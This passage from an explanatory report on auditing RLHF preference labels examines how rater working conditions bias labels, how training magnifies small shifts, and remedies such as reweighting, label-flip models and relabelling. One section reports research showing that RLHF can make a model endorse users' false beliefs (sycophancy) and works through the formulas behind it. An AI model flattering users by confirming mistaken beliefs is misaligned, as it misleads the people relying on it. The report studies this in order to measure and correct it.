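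None of the experiments with human raters by Wen, Wu or Liu and their colleagues used a list experiment or randomised response. It is unclear whether anyone has tried either method on people who rate chatbot responses, and a vendor that had done so privately would have little reason to publish the result. The evidence that these methods work comes from surveys, where people answer a few questions once. Raters who have to draw a card hundreds of times a day may well stop doing it.

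### Cost, suspicion and consent

Developers are most likely to object to the cost of the experiment. The project would have spent much of this money anyway, because both groups produce labels that the developer can use if the distortion is small. The extra cost comes from the neutral condition. At $20 an hour, raising the time allowed from five minutes to eight adds $1 per label, or $26,000 for the 26,000 labels in the neutral group. A developer that finds this too expensive can first test for a larger effect, since detecting an effect of 6 points takes a quarter as many labels as detecting one of 3.

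Raters may also change their behaviour because they know about the test. A rater who hears that the company has lifted the deadline to study rushed work may take unusual care, which would exaggerate the deadline's effect. Faltings and colleagues tried to avoid suspicion by offering only one pay scheme at a time. They ran each scheme in a morning and an evening batch of 50 tasks on weekdays, and discarded answers from people who had already seen the image. This hid the comparison, but raters were not randomly assigned to schemes, so a difference between schemes could come from who was online that day.

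Assigning raters privately, as Ho and colleagues did, is usually better. Each rater sees a complete set of ordinary rules and no mention of the alternatives. Afterwards, the auditor can ask raters what they thought the rules were for and check whether those who guessed correctly answered differently. Running the test for several weeks also helps, because any new rule may get more attention in its first few days.

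Even the "neutral" condition can put pressure on workers. Ho and colleagues found this with ordinary flat pay when they asked 1,000 workers to find 20 spelling errors in an article for $0.50. They told some workers that they would be paid if they found at least one error, and gave the others no such guarantee. Among workers with no bonus, those with the guarantee found 1.5 fewer errors on average. Those without it probably worked harder because they feared that the client would reject poor work. When that happens on Mechanical Turk, workers lose the payment and some of their reputation.

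The guarantee reduced that fear somewhat, but apparently it also reduced effort. An auditor who removes a threat from preference raters faces the same problem. If A's share falls from 80% to 66%, raters may have stopped following the reviewer's taste, or they may have stopped reading and begun to choose at random. Golden questions can help distinguish these explanations. If accuracy on them is 95% in both groups, carelessness probably doesn't explain the fall.

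Raters also respond to what they believe a rule means. In another experiment by Ho and colleagues, one group could earn a $1 bonus by finding five errors in an article, and another by finding 25% of the errors that other workers found. The researchers had planted 20 errors, so the two targets were practically the same. The second group still found 1.9 more errors on average, perhaps because its members did not know how many they needed. An auditor comparing a bonus with flat pay should therefore use the vendor's actual wording, because different wording may create a different pressure from the one raters face.

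Consent is harder to obtain from employees than from volunteers, because refusing an employer can feel risky. Raters should know that the company varies working conditions for research, that they can decline, and that their answers in the study will not affect their standing. They do not need to know the hypothesis until the study ends. If one group earns less because of its pay rule, the company can make up the difference afterwards.

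Experiments involving distressing material need stricter limits. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest comparing raters under neutral and induced-stress conditions, and comparing raters with and without clinical training in regulating their emotions. They say such studies need ethical review because they risk retraumatising people. For raters who already do this work, an auditor could test the same hypothesis by reducing stress instead of adding it. If a vendor can move only half of its moderators to ordinary prompts this month, it can choose them at random and move the rest next month. During the first month, the auditor can compare how the two groups label the same set of ordinary items, without anyone having to read anything worse than their job already required.

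## Estimating how much a distortion matters, and correcting for it

After estimating how far a working condition shifts the labels, an auditor needs to check whether the shift is large enough to change the trained model. A small shift can matter a lot when two responses are close in quality, but hardly at all when one is clearly better. Correcting the shift is harder than measuring it, because every correction relies on an assumption that may be wrong, and a wrong assumption can make the data worse.

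### From shifted labels to a changed model

If a fraction f of the labels comes from raters under pressure, and the pressure raises their chance of choosing the warm response by d, the overall share choosing it rises by f × d. For example, if 20% of labels come from these raters and their chance rises by 15 percentage points, an overall share of 50% becomes 53%. Collecting more labels makes the estimate of 53% more precise but does not bring it back to 50%. This arithmetic comes from Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, who add that correlation between raters doesn't change the average shift and only makes it harder to estimate.

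A reward model that fits the comparison exactly gives the warm response a score advantage of ln(0.53/0.47), or 0.12. The effect on the language model depends on λ, the strength of the penalty for departing from the starting model. The developer maximises the average score minus λ times a measure of how far the new model's probabilities have moved from the old ones. The ideal solution is:

new probability of a response ∝ starting probability × exp(score / λ)

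The score advantage therefore multiplies the odds of the warm response over the terse one by exp(0.12 / λ). The table assumes the starting model was equally likely to give either response.

| λ | Odds multiplied by | New chance of the warm response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.13 | 53% |
| 0.1 | 3.3 | 77% |
| 0.05 | 11 | 92% |

With λ at 1, the model reproduces the raters' split. A weaker penalty exaggerates the split, and with no penalty the model would always give the warm response. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses this extreme case to show that any majority, however small, can completely determine the model's behaviour.

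A distortion therefore matters most where honest raters would split almost evenly. If 48% of them would prefer the warm response and pressure raises this to 51%, a model trained with λ at 0.1 gives that response 60% of the time instead of 31%. An increase from 90% to 93% would have no visible effect, because the model would already give that response almost every time.

These figures describe an ideal optimum that real training may not reach. A reward model has to fit many thousands of comparisons, so it may smooth away a shift that affects only a few of them. It may also spread the shift, for example by learning from prompts about grief that warmth is good everywhere. Developers usually stop training before the optimum, and a model chooses among a vast number of responses, not two. The effect of λ also depends on the scale of the scores, since doubling every score has the same effect as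 halving λ. The 20% and 15 points are illustrations, and nobody has published such estimates for real preference raters.

### How biased labels can produce flattery

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when training makes a model agree more often with users who are wrong. They compare responses that endorse a user's false belief with responses that correct it. Under a strong penalty, agreement rises if the endorsing responses score higher on average. If p is the starting model's rate of agreement, the change is roughly:

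change in agreement ≈ p(1 − p) × score gap / λ

With p at 30%, a gap of 0.12 and λ at 1, agreement rises by about 2.5 points. With λ at 0.1 the approximation is poor, and the exact formula gives a rise from 30% to 59% if every endorsing response has the same advantage. At the same λ and gap, a model that starts out agreeing 1% of the time would end up agreeing about 3% of the time. Biased labels therefore have little effect on a starting model that already gives the correct facts a very high probability.

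When the penalty is weak, average scores can wrongly predict the effect of training. Suppose all the correcting responses score 0, while 95% of the endorsing responses score −0.1 and the other 5% score 1. The endorsing responses score lower on average, and with λ at 1, training slightly reduces agreement. With λ at 0.1, training favors the few high-scoring responses so strongly that the model ends up agreeing almost always.

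Shapira and colleagues trace the score gap back to the labels with a statistic that an auditor can adapt to warmth, length or any other suspected feature. Using only mixed pairs, in which just one response has the feature, the auditor calculates the log-odds that this response wins each pair and averages them. If the reward model can fit the preferences exactly, a positive average means that responses with the feature score higher.

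The average log-odds can favour one kind of response even when most votes favour the other. In an invented example, endorsing responses win 60% of the votes in each of nine mixed pairs and 1% in a tenth. They win 54% of all votes, but their average log-odds is slightly negative, so the reward model would favour correction on average. Calculating the average log-odds requires either several labels per pair or a model that estimates the probabilities. Most preference datasets have only one label per pair, so the auditor would usually have to rely on estimated probabilities.

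In the experiment, the researchers added a user's mistaken view to factual questions, such as a wrong answer the user was leaning towards. For each prompt, they generated 64 responses that endorsed the view and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with public reward models. The endorsing responses scored higher on average for roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. When the researchers picked the highest-scoring response from a growing number of language model candidates, agreement with the user's view became more common on those prompts and less common on the rest, as the theory predicts.

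This is good evidence that the score gap predicts the direction of the change, but weaker evidence about raters, because the researchers started from finished reward models. A reward model might score the wrong answer higher because raters liked agreement or because it could not identify the right answer. Shapira and colleagues suspect, but have not tested, that the bias is stronger when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the responses, since people may prefer to see their mistaken beliefs confirmed.

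They also propose correcting for this during training by subtracting a penalty from the score of any response that endorses a false belief. If all such responses score 0.12 too high, a penalty of 0.12 keeps agreement at the starting model's rate with the smallest possible change to the trained model. The developer needs software that recognises agreement reliably, even when the model exploits the software's mistakes. The method suits false beliefs better than matters of taste such as warmth, because holding warmth at the starting model's level would be right only if people had no real preference for more of it.

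### Why accuracy on held-out labels is a poor check

Developers usually test a reward model by setting aside some labelled comparisons and counting how often it predicts the winner. Wu, whose study of switched choices appeared earlier, also tested whether this check reveals bad labels. The experiment used Anthropic's public dataset, with 160,800 comparisons for training and 8,552 for testing. Wu randomly swapped the winner and loser in 0%, 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of the training comparisons and left the test set unchanged. Wu then trained DeBERTa (86 million parameters) and Gemma-2-2B (about two billion) as reward models, several times each.

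For DeBERTa, swapping about 16% of labels halved the average score gap between chosen and rejected responses, while for Gemma it took about 33%. Accuracy fell much more slowly than the gap did.

| Training labels swapped | Fall in accuracy on the test set |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 points |
| 20% | 2.5 points |
| 30% | 4.5 points |
| 50% | 17.4 points |

Wu describes accuracy as "virtually unchanged", which is fair at 10% but not at 50%, where the model was no better than chance. Arithmetic predicts most of this pattern. If 80% of raters prefer A and random swaps flip 20% of labels, A's share falls to 68%. The score difference drops from 1.39 to 0.75, but A still scores higher, and accuracy depends only on which response scores higher. The smaller score difference is also less harmful than it sounds, because a developer can offset it by lowering λ.

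Wu then tested whether the damaged reward models could still select good responses. A language model wrote 64 responses to each of 200 prompts, and the reward model trained on unswapped labels scored the response that each reward model ranked highest. With half the labels swapped, the selected responses were no better than random ones, although the damaged model's own scores rose as it had more responses to choose from. That rise is weak evidence that the model can select good responses, since the highest of 64 random numbers also tends to be higher than the highest of two. Because the model used for scoring was trained on the original labels, the test measures distance from those labels, not from what people want.

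In another test, Wu swapped the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest score differences. DeBERTa then changed its preferred response in 40% of test pairs, compared with 20% after the same number of random swaps and 23% after swapping the pairs with the largest differences. This is worrying because pressure mainly affects close comparisons. It is also surprising, because reversing the clearest pairs ought to provide the most misleading examples, so somebody should repeat the test before auditors rely on the result.

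Other evidence suggests that random errors can do more harm than these accuracy figures imply. *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Gao, Alon and Metzler, which found that a 10% increase in flipped labels can reduce a trained model's win rate by 30%.

Random swaps are a poor imitation of shared pressure. The table below uses invented numbers to compare the two on three pairs of responses. In each pair, the shared pressure adds 0.4 to the warm response's score. The last row gives the best accuracy any reward model could achieve on held-out labels with the same errors as the training labels.

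| | Honest labels | 20% swapped at random | Shared pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pair 1, share choosing warm | 45% | 47% | 55% |
| Pair 2, share choosing warm | 60% | 56% | 69% |
| Pair 3, share choosing warm | 90% | 74% | 93% |
| Best possible accuracy | 68% | 61% | 72% |

The random swaps pull every share towards 50% but don't change any of the three winners. The shared pressure reverses the winner of the first pair, yet a model can reach the highest accuracy on this dataset because pressured raters are easier to predict. An audit that relies on held-out accuracy would rank that dataset above the honest data. Wu's experiment could not show this because its test labels did not contain the added errors.

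Systematic errors can go unnoticed for a long time. Wu recounts that a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset, affected which response was labeled as preferred in nearly half of all examples. People found it by reading the data months after its release.

The better check is to compare the reward model's predictions with held-out labels collected under neutral conditions. For the first pair in the table, the model would predict that 55% of raters choose the warm response, while unpressured raters choose it 45% of the time. The auditor should make this comparison separately for each suspected feature, since errors in opposite directions can cancel out in a single accuracy figure.

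### Choosing a remedy

| Remedy | What it assumes | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Drop raters | Bad labels come from identifiable people whose tastes are typical | It removes a minority view |
| Reweight to the population | Within each group, raters resemble the public | It leaves process distortion in place |
| Model the condition | The condition varied for reasons unrelated to taste | It subtracts real differences between people or items |
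| Model label flips | Errors reverse a label equally often in both directions | It enlarges a shared bias |
| Collect again | The new conditions are neutral | Old habits or new raters change the answers |

#### Dropping raters

Removing raters who disagree with the others is a common response to poor agreement. *Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment* (2025) reviewed datasets of argument quality ratings and found three whose creators had excluded annotators for being inconsistent with their colleagues. *The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of annotation research, warns that this practice mistakes the agreement it creates for data quality. That warning is sound for matters of taste, but the paper goes too far in claiming that high agreement scores require removing people or labels that diverge, since raters also agree when the answer is obvious.

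In a hypothetical example, 60% of the population prefers warm responses, as do 70 of the 100 raters in a pool. The other 30 raters prefer terse ones. The vendor drops the 20 raters who disagree with the majority most often, all of whom prefer terse responses. The share choosing warm responses rises from 70% to 87.5%, so the selection effect, the gap between the raters and the population, grows from 10 points to 27.5. The chance that two randomly chosen raters agree rises from 58% to 78%.

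The raters who disagree with the majority may also be the ones who know most. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026) gives the example of coded insults that only members of the targeted group recognise. If three raters from that group, in a pool of 100, flag a message as abusive, a filter based on agreement counts them as wrong.

Dropping raters who contradict themselves favours people with strong views. Suppose that 30 raters always choose the warm response, 10 always choose the terse one, and 60 lean towards terse but choose it only 60% of the time. Together they choose warm 54% of the time. If the vendor removes the 60 inconsistent raters, the figure rises to 75%, even though 70 of the original 100 preferred terse. Filtering by consistency reversed 18.6% of the majority verdicts in PluriHarms, so this could happen in real data too.

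Ghafouri and colleagues suggest handling unreliable responses according to their cause. They would exclude or give less weight to answers where the rater had no preference, use constructed preferences with caution, and repair the task if raters misunderstood it. This is more defensible than removing raters, but it requires knowing which cause applies. Failing golden questions with clear factual answers is a better reason to drop a rater than disagreeing with others. Even then, the auditor should compare the preferences of the dropped raters with those of the raters who remain.

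#### Reweighting to the target population

Reweighting deals with selection effects by giving more weight to groups that the pool underrepresents. Suppose 80% of raters are under 40, compared with half of the target population. The younger raters choose the warm response 70% of the time and the older ones 40%, so the pool as a whole chooses it 64% of the time. Weighting the two age groups equally lowers that figure to 55%. It also makes the estimate less precise, because 10,000 independent labels would give only as much precision as 6,400 equally weighted ones.

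The correction works only if the older raters are like other older people, and people who rate chatbot responses for a living may not be. It also needs demographic details that projects often lack. The review of argument datasets found such details for crowdworkers in only eight of them. If a bonus has raised everyone's share of warm choices by 8 points, the reweighted 55% still includes those 8 points.

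An auditor can't recover the missing group sizes from overall results. Suppose half of the raters rank three responses A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A. Every pairwise comparison is then tied, as it would be if half ranked them B, A, C and the other half C, A, B. But half the raters in the first pool like A best, and nobody in the second pool does. Kim and colleagues show that pairwise totals generally allow only a range of possible group sizes to be inferred, and propose a training method that works within that range. Rater codes can narrow that range if each person has compared several responses to the same prompt.

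#### Modelling the condition

If some labels came from pressured raters and others did not, the auditor can estimate the effect of the pressure and predict what the labels would have been without it. With the invented shares of 62% under production conditions and 54% under neutral ones, the model would be:

log-odds of choosing warm = 0.16 + 0.33 × pressure

Here, pressure is 1 for ratings made under production conditions and 0 for ratings made under neutral ones. A developer can also give a reward model this value during training, then set it to 0 whenever the model scores a response.

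The estimate is most credible if raters were randomly assigned to work under pressure, as in the experiments described earlier. Otherwise, the 0.33 may partly reflect differences between workforces. If all raters worked under pressure, the data cannot be used to estimate its effect.

An average correction can also be wrong for every prompt. Suppose pressure raises the warm share by 16 points on half of the prompts and has no effect on the rest. Subtracting the average of 8 points leaves the affected prompts 8 points too warm and makes the others 8 points too cold. The auditor therefore needs separate estimates for different types of prompt, with enough labels for each. Uncertainty in the estimated effect also makes the corrected share uncertain. If the 8-point effect has a typical error of 2 points, the corrected share of 54% could plausibly be from 50% to 58%, before counting the error in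 the labels.

#### Modelling flipped labels

Label-flipping models treat a rater's true choice as something that a later mistake may reverse. If p is the true share preferring A and ε is the chance of a flip, the expected share in the data is:

observed share = (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p)

If the observed share is 62% and 20% of labels are flipped, the true share is 70%. But a true share of 80% with 30% of labels flipped would also give 62%, so we cannot work out how common flips are from a single comparison.

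Xu and colleagues try to solve this by estimating a separate flip probability for each comparison, based on the lengths of the two responses, how predictable each one is to the language model, and the difference between their scores. The method alternates between training the language model and updating the flip probabilities. They prove that if the flip probabilities are accurate, the model would learn the same preferences as it would from clean data.

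In simulations with 40% of the UltraFeedback training labels flipped, a one-billion-parameter model trained this way picked the right response in 71% of clean test comparisons, compared with 52% for ordinary direct preference optimisation and 54% for the best rival method. The advantage was smaller when another AI model judged its written responses against the starting model's. Its win rate was then 69.8%, compared with 67.3% for the best rival.

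The simulations suited the method. Xu and colleagues calculated each comparison's flip probability from features such as length, then reversed every comparison whose probability passed 80%. The correction could therefore use length to learn which kinds of comparison were reversed. For these tests, Xu and colleagues had also removed UltraFeedback comparisons with small score differences, which are the most exposed to rater pressure.

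Pressure that favours one kind of response breaks the model's main assumption. The model's flip probability depends on the responses' average length and the size of the difference in length, but not on which response is longer. The model therefore cannot represent raters who switch from the short response to the long one but never the other way. Suppose raters' true preferences are split 50–50, and a deadline raises the long response's share to 60%. A correction that assumes 20% flips in both directions estimates the true share as 67%, which is further from 50% than the uncorrected data.

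Ghafouri and colleagues object more generally that a single noise model treats answers with no preference behind them the same as genuine but unsettled views. A flip model would at least suit errors that don't depend on the responses, such as a software fault that sometimes records the wrong button.

#### Collecting again

New labels collected under neutral conditions avoid most of these statistical problems, and the auditor does not have to replace the whole dataset. At $20 an hour and eight minutes per comparison, relabelling all 40,000 comparisons would cost about $107,000. If the shift affects only the 4,000 comparisons about grief, relabelling those would cost about $10,700.

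The auditor should choose which items to relabel by their type, not by which response won. Suppose there is no distortion and 60% of raters prefer the warm response on every item. If the auditor relabels only the items that the warm response won, the warm response will win about 60% of those again, and its share of the whole dataset will wrongly fall from about 60% to about 36%.

An auditor can also use a random sample to correct an average. If the same raters relabel 1,000 randomly chosen items under neutral conditions and the warm share falls from 61% to 53%, the auditor can subtract 8 points from the full dataset's share. This does not identify which of the other labels are wrong, so a developer who wants to train on them still needs one of the models above.

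Collecting labels again under less pressure won't correct the distortion if raters keep the habits they learned earlier. New raters avoid that problem, but a change in the results could then come from the different people rather than the reduced pressure. Having some old and some new raters label the same items would show whether the choice of raters matters.

### Setting bounds when no correction is possible

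Sometimes an auditor knows that part of the data is unreliable but not which labels or in which direction. A range is then more honest than a corrected number. If s is the share choosing A and t is the share of tainted labels, the share of A among the untainted labels lies between these limits:

lowest = (s − t) / (1 − t)
highest = s / (1 − t)

Suppose 60 of every 100 labels favour A and up to 20 may be tainted. If all 20 tainted labels chose A, then 40 of the 80 untainted ones did, or 50%. If none of the 20 chose A, then 60 of the 80 did, or 75%. When this calculation gives a result below 0% or above 100%, the result is set to 0% or 100%.

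This range describes only the untainted labels. The raters who gave the tainted labels also have preferences, which could all favour A or all favour B, so the share of all raters who honestly prefer A lies between 40% and 80%. An auditor who reports the narrower range should say that it leaves out those raters.

Training can magnify the difference between the ends of this range. With λ at 0.1 and a starting model that gives A and B equal probability, a share of 50% leaves them equally likely in the ideal model, while a share of 75% makes A about 59,000 times as likely as B. If A had won 90% of all the labels, its share of the untainted labels would be at least 87.5%, and A would win under any assumption about the tainted ones.

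Extra knowledge narrows the range. If the only plausible pressure favours A, honest answers cannot favour A more than the labels do, so the range for all raters shrinks from 40–80% to 40–60%. If payroll records show that pressured raters supplied at most 10% of the labels, A's share of the untainted labels lies between 56% and 67%. These limits do not include random error, which the auditor should add using the design effect.

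### What to publish with the dataset

Repeating an audit requires the labels from before any cleaning, but the usual standards for describing annotation require less. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (2026) assessed how language-processing papers reported human annotation between 2018 and 2025. It recorded whether a paper described any filtering of annotators or labels, and how disagreements were resolved, for instance by majority vote, expert decision or discussion. A paper could meet the filtering criterion by mentioning an attention check, without reporting how many people the check removed.

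Along with the record of working conditions, a developer should publish:

- every original label, with its display order and a mark on any label that the developer later changed or excluded
- each exclusion rule, the number of raters and labels it removed, and the main results with and without them
- whether the labels should represent preferences or a policy, whose preferences they are, and whether raters wrote the prompts they judged
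- the repeated items and golden questions, once they are no longer in use, and any labels collected under neutral conditions
- the estimated shift for each type of item, with its uncertainty and the correlations behind the design effect
- any weights or correction model, with the code and the population figures used
- the value of λ, the scale of the reward scores, and the reward model's results on the neutral labels

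Individual labels matter even if the developer trains on only one verdict per item. *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (2025) notes that keeping only the majority's answer can systematically underrepresent minority annotators, and nobody can correct this underrepresentation from the verdicts alone.

Some of these records could let a supervisor identify a rater who criticised the rules, for example by combining a rater code with a small team, a country and exact working hours. The developer can round times and merge small teams in the published version, and let independent auditors see the full records under a confidentiality agreement. It should state what it has withheld, because a test for drift within a shift will not work on times rounded to the nearest day.
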